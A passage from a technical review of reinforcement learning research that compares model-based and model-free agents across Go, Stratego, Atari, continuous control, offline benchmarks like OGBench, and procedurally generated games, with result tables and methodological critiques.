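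Like AlphaGo Zero's bare network, this network learned from a program that searches. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, trains its networks on the results of their own searches. These networks show that training can compress much of what search finds into quick judgments. They don't show that an agent could play chess as well without using a model at any stage, and the ratings don't indicate whether such a network looks ahead internally.

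### Stratego

Stratego is a better test of learning without a planner. Each player has 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent until the pieces meet in battle, and a game often takes hundreds of moves. Hidden pieces make search much harder than in chess, because a planner has to consider every arrangement the opponent might have and what the opponent could infer from the planner's moves.

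DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego by playing against itself, using a model-free method without search. It won 84% of its matches against expert human players on the online platform Gravon, which put it among the top three players in the platform's history. So a model-free agent can become very strong in a long game where only the result counts. DeepNash benefited from a perfect simulator that could generate as many games as it needed, but it did not use the simulator to plan.

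In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a Stratego program that plays far above the level of the best humans and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It combines self-play with search during the game. It also improved on earlier training methods, so its lead over DeepNash, a model-free agent, doesn't measure the value of search alone. Still, DeepNash's success did not show that planning had nothing to add in Stratego.

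### More search, little gain in Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the number of simulations for a trained MuZero across all 57 Atari games. The average score rose slightly as the number increased to about 100 per decision, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and fell a little.

They suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. Hamrick and colleagues' large gain from using the real simulator in Ms. Pacman offers some support for this. Another explanation is that many Atari decisions don't need much lookahead, as the tests of random play on short Atari tasks suggested.

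Go and Atari results are also measured on different scales. An Elo rating can keep rising as long as one program beats another, but some Atari games have a maximum score. MuZero already scores the maximum of 21 in Pong, so more search can't improve its result. The comparison is therefore evidence that the value of search differs between Go and Atari, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

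In Ms. Pacman, search mattered much more in training than in play. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's learning method with Q-learning and removed the search, while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. This model-free version matched the final score of R2D2, a leading Q-learning agent, but learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score. In the full results, MuZero scored 243,401 in Ms. Pacman and R2D2 scored 42,282.

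"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" suggests that search may give a clearer learning signal than Q-learning's targets, which are both biased and noisy. However, the comparison between MuZero and its Q-learning version did not use equal computation, since only MuZero searched. The paper also trained MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man with different amounts of search, then tested every version with 50 simulations per move. Training with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions, was enough to learn an effective policy, but training with more led to much higher scores.

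### The six games MuZero fails

MuZero scores below the human tester in only six of the 57 Atari games. Researchers commonly class four of these, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye and Venture, as hard to explore, because an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it sees any positive reward. In the other two, Skiing and Solaris, it is hard to work out which earlier action caused a later reward.

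A model-free agent later beat the human score in all 57. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, started from two earlier model-free agents: R2D2, and Never Give Up (NGU), which adds a reward for novelty to R2D2. Agent57 works as follows:

1. A bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations it has not yet seen in the current episode. The bonus grows up to five times larger if the situation is also rare over the whole of training.
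2. The agent learns 32 policies at once. Each gives the bonus a different weight, from zero to 0.3, and has its own discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999. The most exploratory policies have the shortest discount horizons, about 100 decisions, and the one that ignores the bonus has the longest, 10,000.
3. At the start of each episode, a separate controller chooses one of the 32 policies, favouring those with high recent scores but still trying others.
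4. Two separate networks estimate the value of the game's own rewards and the value of the bonus, so that a large bonus doesn't drown out the score.

Badia and colleagues also doubled the length of the sequences used to train the agent's memory, from 80 decisions to 160. None of these changes involves planning with a model.

The table compares scores on four of the most difficult games. MuZero's scores come from Schrittwieser and colleagues. The model-free agents' scores come from Badia and colleagues, who ran a variant of R2D2 with slightly different learning targets. Higher scores are better, including in Skiing, where all scores are negative.

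| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Skiing | Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | −229 | −17,098 | 1,236 |
| Human tester | 4,753 | 6,464 | −4,337 | 12,327 |
| MuZero | 0 | 0 | −29,968 | 57 |
| R2D2 variant | 2,300 | 0 | −14,576 | 6,566 |
| R2D2 variant, longer training sequences | 567 | 0 | −10,784 | 52,501 |
| R2D2 variant, discount factor 0.9999 | 1,665 | 0 | −4,596 | 14,815 |
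| NGU (novelty bonus) | 19,094 | 15,334 | −24,271 | 7,254 |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | 18,756 | −4,203 | 44,200 |

### Exploration explains two of the four

In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, only the agents with a novelty bonus beat the human score. Longer training sequences and a longer discount horizon made no difference in Pitfall and didn't help in Montezuma's Revenge. These results are strong evidence that exploration explains Agent57's lead over MuZero in these two games, although MuZero itself wasn't tested.

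MuZero's search can't make up for missing exploration. Suppose the agent has never seen a reward, so its model predicts a reward and value of 0 everywhere. All actions then have the same Q, and only the policy prior decides where the search goes. If the prior gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a search with 50 simulations will try them about 25, 15 and 10 times. The policy is then trained to match these proportions, which it already does. The agent learns nothing new from searching, however many simulations it runs, and depends on random variation in its play to find the first reward.

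### Skiing and the discount horizon

Skiing poses a different problem because its only reward comes at the end. The player has to pass through all the gates as fast as possible, and the reward is a penalty proportional to the time taken, with five seconds added for each missed gate. NGU's novelty bonus doesn't help, and NGU scores worse than random play.

MuZero's score is worse still, probably because of its discount factor of 0.997. Suppose a quick run ends after 600 decisions with a penalty of 4,000, and a slow one ends after 4,500 decisions with a penalty of 30,000. Discounted to the start of the game at 0.997, the quick run's penalty is about 660 and the slow run's is 0.04, so an agent that maximises the discounted total should delay the finish as long as possible. With a factor of 0.9999, the penalties are about 3,800 and 19,100, and the agent should finish quickly. Schrittwieser and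 colleagues report that R2D2, which also used 0.997, scored −30,022, almost the same as MuZero.

Badia and colleagues found that raising the discount factor to 0.9999, with no other change, improved the R2D2 variant's score in Skiing from −14,576 to −4,596, close to the human score of −4,337. But learning became very unstable when they used this setting in every game, so Agent57's controller chooses the discount factor for each game. In Skiing, it soon settled on the highest value.

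Solaris depends more on the length of the training sequences. Doubling that length raised the R2D2 variant's score about eightfold, to more than four times the human score. Agent57 still beat the human score with the shorter sequences, scoring 17,254, so its other features also help. MuZero's input covers only the last 32 frames and it has no other memory, which may partly explain its poor result in Solaris.

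The model-free agents also failed in Skiing and Solaris until their designers changed the discount or the memory, so neither game is evidence that long reward delays in themselves favour model-free learning. MuZero could also use a higher discount factor or a novelty bonus, and these experiments don't show whether its search would then give it an advantage.

### What the overall scores leave out

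The average scores lead to a different conclusion, and one published comparison of them contains an error. Badia and colleagues list MuZero's scores on Beam Rider and Asteroids with an extra digit each, which raises its mean score from 4,999% of the human level to 5,662% and its median from 2,041% to 2,382%. With the correct figures, an R2D2 variant that chooses its own discount in each game, but has no novelty bonus, beats MuZero on both measures, with a mean of 5,462% and a median of 2,358%.

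In James Bond, an adjustable discount raises the score of an R2D2 variant from about 30,000 to about 158,000, compared with 41,063 for MuZero. The ordinary variant learns to clear the game, while the one with the adjustable discount learns to delay the end of the game so that it can keep collecting rewards. But MuZero, which uses search, keeps a large lead in other games. In Ms. Pacman, the R2D2 variant with the adjustable discount scores 62,596 and Agent57 scores 63,994, each about a quarter of MuZero's score.

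The agents in these comparisons trained on different amounts of experience. MuZero had 20 billion frames per game, about ten years of play at normal speed. Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion, about 41 years of play, to do so in Skiing. Badia and colleagues attribute this to the high discount factor, which makes total rewards vary more between episodes, so the agent needs more data to learn from them. The theory of Q-learning likewise predicts that a longer discount horizon requires more data. Badia and colleagues also report each agent's best score during training, which makes their agents look better relative to MuZero.

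Model-free agents have since needed much less data. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduces MEME, a successor to Agent57. Cutting 78 billion frames by a factor of 200 leaves about 390 million, or two and a half months of play. When both agents had 1 billion frames, MEME beat Agent57 in all of the first twelve games in alphabetical order, often by a factor of ten or more. In six of those games, MEME with 1 billion frames also beat Agent57 with 90 billion. In Asterix, MEME scored 861,781 after only 200 million frames, not far below MuZero's 998,425 after 20 billion. In Alien, it still scored far below MuZero, with 83,683 after 1 billion frames compared with MuZero's 741,813.

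The amount of experience a model-free agent needs to learn from long-delayed rewards depends heavily on its design. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames on Skiing, but a different model-free design can need fewer.

### Two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark tests learning from little data. It allows an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, which is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, per game. One would expect a model to help most in this setting.

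EfficientZero (2021) adapted MuZero to this setting. It trains its model to predict the next hidden state as well as rewards and values, so the model can learn from every step, even those without a reward. It also predicts the total reward over several steps, because it is hard to predict exactly when a reward will arrive. EfficientZero reached a mean of 194% of the human score and a median of 109%. It was the first agent to pass the human level on this benchmark by either measure.

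BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster", 2023) closed most of the gap without planning. It is a Q-learning agent with a much larger network than earlier ones. It updates the network eight times for each decision and regularly resets part of it to keep it from overfitting to early data. Its mean of 225% was higher than EfficientZero's and its median of 92% was lower. The two were almost level on the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. EfficientZero V2 (2024), which again uses search, then reached a mean of 243% and a median of 129%.

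All these agents made the same number of real decisions, but their computation differed. EfficientZero runs a tree search for each decision, while BBF uses its extra computation for a larger network and more updates. BBF also falls near the border between model-free and model-based agents, because it trains its network to predict its own future hidden states, given the actions taken, but uses these predictions only to learn better features. The results suggest that when data is limited, much of a learned model's value comes from what the network learns by making predictions, and search adds a smaller amount.

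BBF also adjusts its horizon as it learns. After each reset, it starts with 10-step returns and a discount factor of 0.97 (a horizon of about 33 decisions), then moves gradually to 3-step returns and a factor of 0.997. The early settings let it learn quickly from a few noisy rewards, and the later ones give more weight to distant rewards.

Atari 100k provides little evidence about long tasks, however. Its 26 games leave out Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where rewards are rare, and Skiing and Solaris, where they come late. An agent that needs a discount horizon of thousands of decisions would also see only a few complete episodes of a long game in the benchmark's two hours of play. The small difference between the best model-based and model-free agents on Atari 100k may therefore not hold in games with rare or late rewards.

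## Continuous control

The Atari results don't separate the effect of task length from the effects of exploration, memory and the timing of rewards. In continuous control, an agent sets the forces or target positions of a robot's joints many times a second, so its actions are numbers on a continuous scale instead of button presses. Simulated robots allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can lengthen a task by adding an object or enlarging a maze while keeping the same robot and physics. However, most of the well-known results come from test suites that don't vary length in this way.

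### Planning a few steps ahead

TD-MPC2 is the model-based agent with the best-known record on these suites. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, designed it to plan every time it acts. Its network compresses the robot's sensor readings into a latent state, which is a list of numbers, and learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and a Q-value. Like MuZero, it never reconstructs its observations. It chooses an action as follows:

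1. Draw a batch of short action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, and add some that a policy network proposes.
2. Run each sequence through the model. Score it by the predicted rewards along the way plus the discounted Q-value of the last latent state.
3. Move the distribution towards the sequences with high scores, and repeat a fixed number of times.
4. Carry out only the first action, and begin the next search from the current result shifted by one step.

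The default lookahead is three steps. If a robot earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, three predicted rewards make up about 3 of the 100 points of discounted return. The other 97 must come from the Q-function, which the agent trains by TD learning.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 tasks from four suites, including the DeepMind Control Suite. It learned from less data than the model-free agent SAC and the model-based agent Dreamer, and reached higher final scores in all four suites. TD-MPC2 used the same settings for every task, while SAC had settings chosen for each one. TD-MPC2 had a large lead on the most complicated bodies, a humanoid with 21 controls and a dog with 38.

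Part of that lead has little to do with having a model. On the dog tasks, both SAC, which is model-free, and Dreamer, which is model-based, failed because of numerical instability. On ten tasks with only camera images as input, TD-MPC2 did about as well as Dreamer and DrQ-v2, a model-free agent. However, the advantage on complicated bodies fits Tu and Recht's result for linear systems, where the benefit of a model grew with the size of the state and not with the horizon.

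Model-free agents have improved since SAC was introduced in 2018. BRO, a 2024 agent, combines SAC with a much larger and more heavily regularised value network. Its developers reported that it beat the leading model-based agents and was the first model-free agent to come close to the best possible scores on the dog and humanoid tasks. SimBa, from the same year, changes only the design of SAC's network. Its developers reported that it matched or beat the best existing agents on several suites, including HumanoidBench, a set of walking and manipulation tasks for a simulated humanoid with hands.

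MR.Q (2025) is harder to classify because it learns to predict rewards and its own next latent state, but uses these predictions only to learn better features, not to plan or simulate experience. It was competitive with Dreamer and TD-MPC2 across several benchmarks. Predicting the future also helped BBF, another agent that doesn't search, succeed on Atari with limited data.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents of the mid-2020s for continuous control, with robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems. But the performance of the model-free agents that followed SAC suggests that much of the gap measured in 2023 was due to a weak model-free baseline.

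### A gain in one suite and a loss in another

The choice of test suite can even reverse the gap between model-based and model-free methods. MBPO, which trains SAC on short model rollouts from real states, became known for its results on OpenAI Gym, which includes several simulated robots. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) also tested it on the DeepMind Control Suite, using single-step rollouts and the same MBPO settings in both suites. The two suites use the same physics engine and have similar tasks, but differ in physical parameters, rewards and the rules for ending an episode.

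MBPO beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. On six of the 15 DeepMind Control tasks, it never improved on a randomly initialised policy, while SAC began to learn immediately. On the other nine, it was slower than SAC or about level with it. Since MBPO without its simulated data is SAC, the simulated data must have caused the failures. Aligned Latent Models, another agent that trains on simulated experience, failed on the same six tasks but did well without the simulation.

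Compounding error can't be the cause, because a one-step rollout has no earlier error to compound. The model was sometimes poor at predicting even that one step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured its error as a percentage of the size of the true outcome. In all six Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25%. In the failed tasks with a one-legged hopper, it settled above 100%, which is worse than always predicting zero. In the other failed tasks, it stayed above 25%. The researchers also tried remedies for overestimated values, for networks that lose their ability to learn, and for inaccurate models, but none consistently closed the gap between the suites.

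MBPO's failure on the DeepMind Control Suite doesn't extend to every agent that learns from simulated experience, since Dreamer needs little data there. But it shows how easily a difference between benchmarks could be mistaken for an effect of episode length. MBPO's advantage can disappear between Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, even though standard episodes in both last 1,000 steps. If the second suite had used longer episodes, researchers might have blamed the horizon.

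The problem went largely unnoticed for years. By late 2024, about 1,000 papers had cited MBPO, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two that tested it on the DeepMind Control Suite. Computing time was probably one reason. They estimate that their six-task comparison would have taken more than 100 days on one graphics processor with the original code. Their faster version took about four days.

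### Why fixed-length tasks can't show an effect of horizon

Every task in the DeepMind Control Suite normally lasts 1,000 steps, so the suite has no short and long versions to compare. Episodes in Meta-World, which Hansen and colleagues also used to test TD-MPC2, last only 200 steps. But Meta-World tasks use a robot arm to manipulate objects such as doors, and the suite measures success rate instead of total reward. Any difference in the model-based advantage between the two suites could come from the robot, the objects or the scoring, rather than episode length.

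Frequent rewards are another obstacle, because they keep the reward delay short even in long episodes. If an episode were ten times as long, a robot that walks steadily would earn about ten times as much reward under either agent, so the ratio between the agents' scores would barely change.

Longer episodes wouldn't make prediction harder for the model either, because TD-MPC2 and MBPO look ahead the same number of steps regardless of episode length. Some tasks in the suite, such as Acrobot, give sparse rewards, and Acrobot gained the most from search in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments. But Acrobot lasts 1,000 steps like the other tasks, so its result is evidence about how hard the reward is to find, not about task length.

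A proper test of the effect of task horizon needs tasks that use the same robot and the same kind of reward but differ in how many steps a solution takes. OGBench, a 2025 benchmark, nearly meets these conditions.

### Mazes, cubes and a billion recorded steps

OGBench tests offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out for itself. Its tasks come in families:

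- In the cube tasks, a robot arm moves one or more cubes to given positions.
- In the puzzle tasks, the arm presses buttons to solve Lights Out, a game in which each press also changes neighbouring buttons.
- In the maze tasks, a simulated humanoid or a four-legged "ant" walks to a goal.

Scripts make the recordings by wandering through the maze, moving random cubes or pressing random buttons. The agent has to combine pieces of this behaviour to reach a particular goal.

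Park and colleagues, who trained Q-learners on a combination lock, also tested whether enough data would let ordinary model-free agents solve OGBench's hardest tasks. They generated up to 1 billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount, for each of the largest humanoid maze, the two largest puzzles, and a new task with eight cubes. They then trained four standard methods on this data, one that imitates the recordings and three that learn values.

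None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. As the data grew, scores often levelled off far below 100%. The recordings weren't the problem, because the same methods generally did well on smaller versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, using recordings from the same scripts. Networks up to 35 times as large helped somewhat but not enough. The researchers also tried transformers, other learning rates and training five times as long. The humanoid maze benefited from longer training, larger batches and a stronger penalty on large weights, but the other three tasks hardly improved.

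The remedies that worked best shortened the horizon in one of two ways. The first is to use n-step returns, so that a reward passes through fewer value estimates on its way back to earlier states. The second is to use a hierarchical policy, in which one network proposes a subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead and another chooses actions to reach it. This makes the policy easier to learn because, even with perfect values, a single network has to learn which joint movement suits each combination of state and distant goal, and in a maze this depends on the whole layout.

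Park and colleagues combined both remedies in an agent called SHARSA:

1. Train a high-level policy to imitate the recordings, by predicting where the robot was n steps later on its way to a goal.
2. Train a low-level policy to imitate the actions that led to each of those states.
3. Learn the value of moving to each possible subgoal from n-step returns.
4. When acting, draw several candidate subgoals from the high-level policy, pick the one with the highest value, and let the low-level policy pursue it.

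N-step returns alone improved scores on many of the tasks, with the networks and the rest of the training unchanged. A hierarchy alone helped on a different set of tasks and was necessary for any success with eight cubes. Only SHARSA scored meaningfully on all four tasks, but it didn't master them with a billion steps.

This is strong evidence that model-free agents need some way to shorten the horizon, but weaker evidence that length alone makes the tasks hard. A task with eight cubes takes more steps than one with two, but it also has far more possible arrangements. The combination lock isolates length better, because making it longer adds little except more steps.

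The experiments also don't measure the gap between model-based and model-free methods, because Park and colleagues tested no model-based agents. They named model-based learning as one possible way to avoid TD learning altogether. SHARSA is close to being model-based. It generates possible future states and chooses among them, which resembles a search one large step deep, but it doesn't predict what a particular action will do.

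### What a shorter horizon can lose

Shortening the horizon could also throw away information the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives three small tasks in which a learner that sees only H-step clips of longer episodes can't find the best policy, even with unlimited data.

In one task, the agent chooses left or right and then walks down a corridor. After more than H steps, it gets 1 point if it went left and nothing if it went right. If every clip starts after the choice and the state doesn't show which way the agent went, the clips are identical for both choices, so they contain no evidence that left is better.

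In another task, a greedy action earns 1 point at each of H + 1 steps but leads to a penalty at the end. With H = 10 and a penalty of 100, the greedy policy earns 11 − 100 = −89, while a patient policy earns 0. An agent that adds up only the rewards before the penalty will choose the greedy policy. In the last task, two corridors end differently, but the agent's network represents them identically, and the clips stop before the ends.

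Nidadala and Guthi propose a safety condition called H-sufficiency, which holds when every policy that produces the same clips as the best policy also earns the same total reward. They present it as a complement to the results of Park and colleagues, since a method can work well on a benchmark and still fail where the condition doesn't hold.

The objection is more serious for agents that learn only from clips than for n-step learners, because the value estimate at the end of an n-step return can carry the penalty of 100 back to the greedy actions. Even one-step clips contain every transition in the task if they start at every step and the state records the earlier choice, and TD learning can then chain those transitions. The three examples depend on removing the first choice, the record of it, or the value estimate.

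N-step returns have a more practical drawback. They can make a good action look bad if the script that generated the recording did something pointless next. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches. Simulating the agent's current policy with a model avoids that assumption.

### Universal horizon models

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) extends the γ-model, which predicts a state at a random, unspecified later time in a single jump. The paper's universal horizon model (UHM) takes the number of steps n as an input and generates a state the agent might reach after exactly n steps of its policy.

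For n = 1, the agent uses the recorded next state as the training target. For larger n, it uses the model's prediction for n − 1 steps, starting from the recorded next state. Errors can therefore pass from short predictions to longer ones, as they do in TD learning. The agent limits these errors by starting with short predictions, lengthening them gradually during training, and capping n.

The agent then uses the model to train a Q-function:

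1. Take a recorded step with reward r, and draw n at random. Small values are the most likely, and any value above the cap becomes the cap.
2. Generate one state n steps ahead, and let the policy choose an action there.
3. If n is below the cap, set the target to r + γ[λR + (1 − λ)Q]/(1 − λγ), where R is the predicted reward and Q the estimated value at that state.
4. If n equals the cap, set the target to r + γQ.

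λ controls how far ahead the targets extend. On the longest tasks, λ is 0.9 and γ is 0.999, so R has a weight of about 8.9. The weight is large because one sampled reward represents all the rewards along the way. Averaged over many draws, this gives the kind of mixed target that Dreamer uses, with 90% of the weight on the target one step later and 10% on the current value estimate, cut off at the cap.

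These settings imply an average n of about 8 and a cap of about 16, while the discount horizon is 1,000 steps. On average, the model therefore predicts less than 1% of the way to the discount horizon, and the Q-function has to estimate the return from the remaining steps, much as in MBPO and TD-MPC2.

Chung and colleagues compared UHM with four agents that learn the policy in the same way but calculate the value targets differently:

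- DTD(λ) takes its targets from recorded sequences. It has no model, so it is the model-free counterpart of UHM.
- MBTD(λ) has a conventional model and simulates one step at a time.
- GHM uses a γ-model, which the paper calls a geometric horizon model.
- A retuned version of an existing agent, ReBRAC, uses one-step targets and no model.

In the cube and humanoid maze tasks, all five agents used the same penalty for departing from the recorded actions, so differences in the penalty can't explain the results.

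### The gap in cubes and mazes

The table shows average success rates in percent, with five goals per task. Data is the number of recorded steps, and the last column is the difference between UHM and DTD(λ) in percentage points.

| Task | Data | DTD(λ), no model | MBTD(λ), stepwise model | UHM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 1 million | 90 | 92 | 92 | +2 |
| Two cubes | 1 million | 4 | 4 | 30 | +26 |
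| Three cubes | 10 million | 1 | 12 | 56 | +55 |
| Four cubes | 10 million | 0 | 0 | 16 | +16 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 1 million | 81 | 64 | 95 | +14 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 1 million | 27 | 16 | 33 | +6 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 10 million | 46 | 5 | 10 | −36 |
| Ant, large maze | 1 million | 93 | 71 | 89 | −4 |
| Ant, giant maze | 1 million | 52 | 27 | 36 | −16 |

The model-based advantage grows from 2 points with one cube to 55 with three, but it shrinks and then reverses as the humanoid's maze gets larger. These opposite trends suggest that task length does not have a consistent effect on the gap.

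However, the trends are less clear than they look because Chung and colleagues changed the training setup for the hardest tasks. For three and four cubes and for the giant humanoid maze, they used ten times the data and twice the training steps, raised λ from 0.8 to 0.9, and ran three repetitions instead of five. Comparisons between these tasks and the easier ones therefore mix the effect of a longer task with the effect of more data and training. UHM's success rate rose from 30% with two cubes to 56% with three, although adding a cube can't make the task easier, and DTD(λ) did better in the giant humanoid maze than in the large one.

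Only comparisons with the same settings are reliable, and they show less dramatic differences. The gap grows by 24 points from one cube to two, but both agents were close to the maximum with one cube, which left little room for a gap. The gap shrinks by 39 points from three cubes to four, mainly because DTD(λ) was already near zero and UHM's success rate fell. The humanoid's 6-point gap in the large maze is smaller than the variation between repetitions, about 10 points for each agent.

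Both sizes of ant maze used the same amount of data. DTD(λ) led by 4 points in the large maze and 16 in the giant one, which supports the trend of model-free learning doing better in larger mazes. However, DTD(λ)'s results in the giant maze varied by about 11 points. The puzzles show no clear trend. Both agents solved 99% of the smallest puzzles, and UHM led by 10, 2 and 6 points on the next three sizes.

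Chung and colleagues suggest that models are still hard to learn accurately in large environments with complicated bodies. That fits the humanoid's result, but the ant has a much simpler body and shows the same tendency. Another explanation is that the recordings are more useful in mazes, where a script walking down a corridor acts much like a good policy, so the recorded rewards are informative. They are less informative in the cube tasks, because a script that has just placed a cube correctly may next pick up the wrong one.

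Another experiment gives this explanation some support. During training in all the main experiments, UHM follows the recorded next action 30% of the time and the policy's own choice otherwise. In one of the giant ant maze tasks, learning was stable only when UHM always followed the recorded action, while one of the two-cube tasks went better when it did so less often. The 30% setting may therefore have held UHM back in the mazes. If this explanation is right, the direction of the gap depends more on how closely a good policy resembles the recordings than on how long the task is.

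Results also depend on the choice of model-based agent. MAC, which predicts the result of several actions at once, solved two-cube tasks 53% of the time, compared with 30% for UHM, and the second-smallest puzzles 78% of the time, compared with 11%. But it almost never succeeded in the humanoid mazes. Chung and colleagues didn't run MAC on the longest tasks, so the table may understate how well model-based agents can do with three or four cubes.

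### Simulating one step at a time

The 25 longest tasks cover three and four cubes, the two largest puzzles and the giant humanoid maze. On these tasks, MBTD(λ), which simulates one step at a time, averaged 5%, the same as the one-step model-free agent. DTD(λ), which is also model-free, averaged 13%, GHM 16% and UHM 22%. More than two thirds of DTD(λ)'s average comes from the maze, and without it DTD(λ) would also average 5%.

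This is the clearest evidence in the benchmark that compounding error can cancel the advantage of a model on long tasks. MBTD(λ) and UHM use the same kind of target and the same settings, and differ mainly in whether the model predicts a later state in one jump or through a chain of its own predictions. Offline learning probably makes the problem worse because, unlike MBPO, an offline agent can't collect new experience where its model is wrong.

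A stepwise model sometimes does better. On a task where the ant moves a ball to a goal, the stepwise method, MBTD(λ), succeeded 47% of the time, UHM 26%, and DTD(λ) 0%. Across the 50 standard tasks, MBTD(λ) averaged 45%, compared with 52% for DTD(λ) and 55% for UHM. It trailed by much more on the long tasks, though those tasks also had more data and longer simulations.

### The same tasks with worse recordings

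Chung and colleagues also tested the agents on 25 tasks with noisy or exploratory recordings, which contain many poor actions. DTD(λ) averaged 23%, no better than the one-step agent, while the model-based agents averaged 32% (MBTD(λ)), 38% (GHM) and 39% (UHM). One would expect this if recorded rewards mislead a learner when the recorded behaviour is bad, and a model helps by simulating a better policy.

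The best example is a set of tasks where the robot arm handles several everyday objects, such as a drawer and a window. With the ordinary recordings, DTD(λ) succeeded 76% of the time and UHM 43%. With noisy recordings, DTD(λ) fell to 6% and UHM rose to 61%. The gap shifted by 88 points in favour of UHM, the model-based method, although the objects and goals were the same. Adding a cube or enlarging a maze changed the gap by at most 42 points, even when the data and training also changed.

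## Procedurally generated worlds and Minecraft

In OGBench's maze tasks, an agent is trained and tested in the same maze. In a procedurally generated game, a program builds a new level for each episode, so the agent keeps meeting new situations however long it trains.

New levels matter because an agent can score highly on a long task from memory, and a memorised route through one maze is useless in the next. Atari games respond in nearly the same way every time, so an agent can memorise a long sequence of actions that works. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for testing agents in other environments.

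An agent can still rely on habits in new levels, though. If it has learned to jump at the edge of a gap, it can do so in any level without simulating anything. A model-free agent that does well on new levels has learned something general, but it hasn't necessarily planned.

### Procgen

Procgen is a set of 16 Atari-like games with randomly generated maps, terrain and backgrounds. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) trained agents on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames, then tested them on new levels. The model-free baseline was a Q-learner with the same code, network and replay method as MuZero, so this is one of the better-controlled comparisons. Scores range from 0, the lowest possible in a game, to 1, the highest.

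| Agent | Average score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model but doesn't plan with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also reconstructs the image | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also learns to recognise which frames can follow the current one | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also predicts its own future hidden states | 0.64 |

Learning a five-step model raised the Q-learner's score by 0.09, evidently by giving the network better features, since the agent never planned with the model. MuZero's planning added another 0.05. The extra self-supervised tasks in the last three rows, which train the network to predict targets taken from the agent's own observations, added between 0.07 and 0.14. Planning therefore helped on new levels, but less than learning to predict did.

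Anand and colleagues counted both search when acting and search for training targets as "planning", so their scores don't separate the two. They also suggest that very shallow planning, perhaps a single step, may be enough in these games. That would fit Hamrick and colleagues' finding that two-step search trees were often enough.

Self-supervised learning barely helped with 10 training levels but helped a great deal with 100 or more. One version of MuZero performed as well after 10 million frames as plain MuZero did after 30 million.

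Images decoded from the networks' hidden states suggest why reconstructing images helped. In a maze game called Chaser, plain MuZero's hidden state encoded the player's exact position in the current frame, but only the version that reconstructed images still encoded it in predictions five steps ahead. In varied worlds, rewards, values and policies may be too weak a signal for a model to learn where things are, although Schrittwieser and colleagues argued that a model need only predict those three.

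Dreamer's lead on Procgen also depends on which model-free agent it is compared with. In their 2023 preprint, Hafner and colleagues trained agents for 50 million steps with an unlimited supply of levels, using a single run per game. The average normalised scores were 66 for Dreamer, 43 for PPO, and 65 for PPG, a variant of PPO that trains its policy and value function in separate phases. In the *Nature* version, with five runs, Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer outperforms PPG.

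The results for individual games are not what one would expect if planning were decisive. In Heist, where the player must collect keys to open locks in a maze, Dreamer scored 8.5 and PPG 3.8. In Maze, which only requires finding the way out, PPO scored 7.9, PPG 7.1 and Dreamer 6.9.

### Meta-World

Procgen changes the layout but keeps the rules and rewards. Meta-World can also change the goal, so a robot arm trained to push an object might have to pick one up. Anand and colleagues trained agents from camera images on sets of 10 or 45 tasks, tested them on tasks they had never trained on, and then let them train on those new tasks for 10 million steps. The table shows success rates in percent.

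| Test | Q-learning | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2 | 97.6 |
| New tasks, no practice | 6.8 | 26.5 |
| New tasks, after practice | 80.1 | 94.1 |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9 | 77.2 |
| New tasks, no practice | 10.8 | 17.7 |
| New tasks, after practice | 78.1 | 76.7 |

MuZero had a clear lead on the tasks it trained on, but both agents mostly failed on new ones. In the 45-task set, practice on the new tasks erased MuZero's lead. Image reconstruction, which had helped on Procgen, made no consistent difference here. Both agents were nearly perfect in an easier test where only the goal's position changed.

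This is probably because an agent can know how the arm and objects move without knowing which outcome earns a reward. Anand and colleagues suggest that finding the reward may be the main obstacle, and that a model trained only on data from old tasks may be inaccurate in the situations a new task leads to. A model can help an agent reach a known kind of goal in a new place, but it is much less useful when the goal is unknown.

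### Crafter and Craftax

Procgen levels are fairly short. Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, has longer chains of dependent steps. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights monsters in a new world each episode, and sees only its immediate surroundings. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), the agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode, plus 0.1 for each health point it gains and minus 0.1 for each one it loses. Craftax-classic is nearly the same game but runs much faster, and the full Craftax is harder, with ten levels instead of one.

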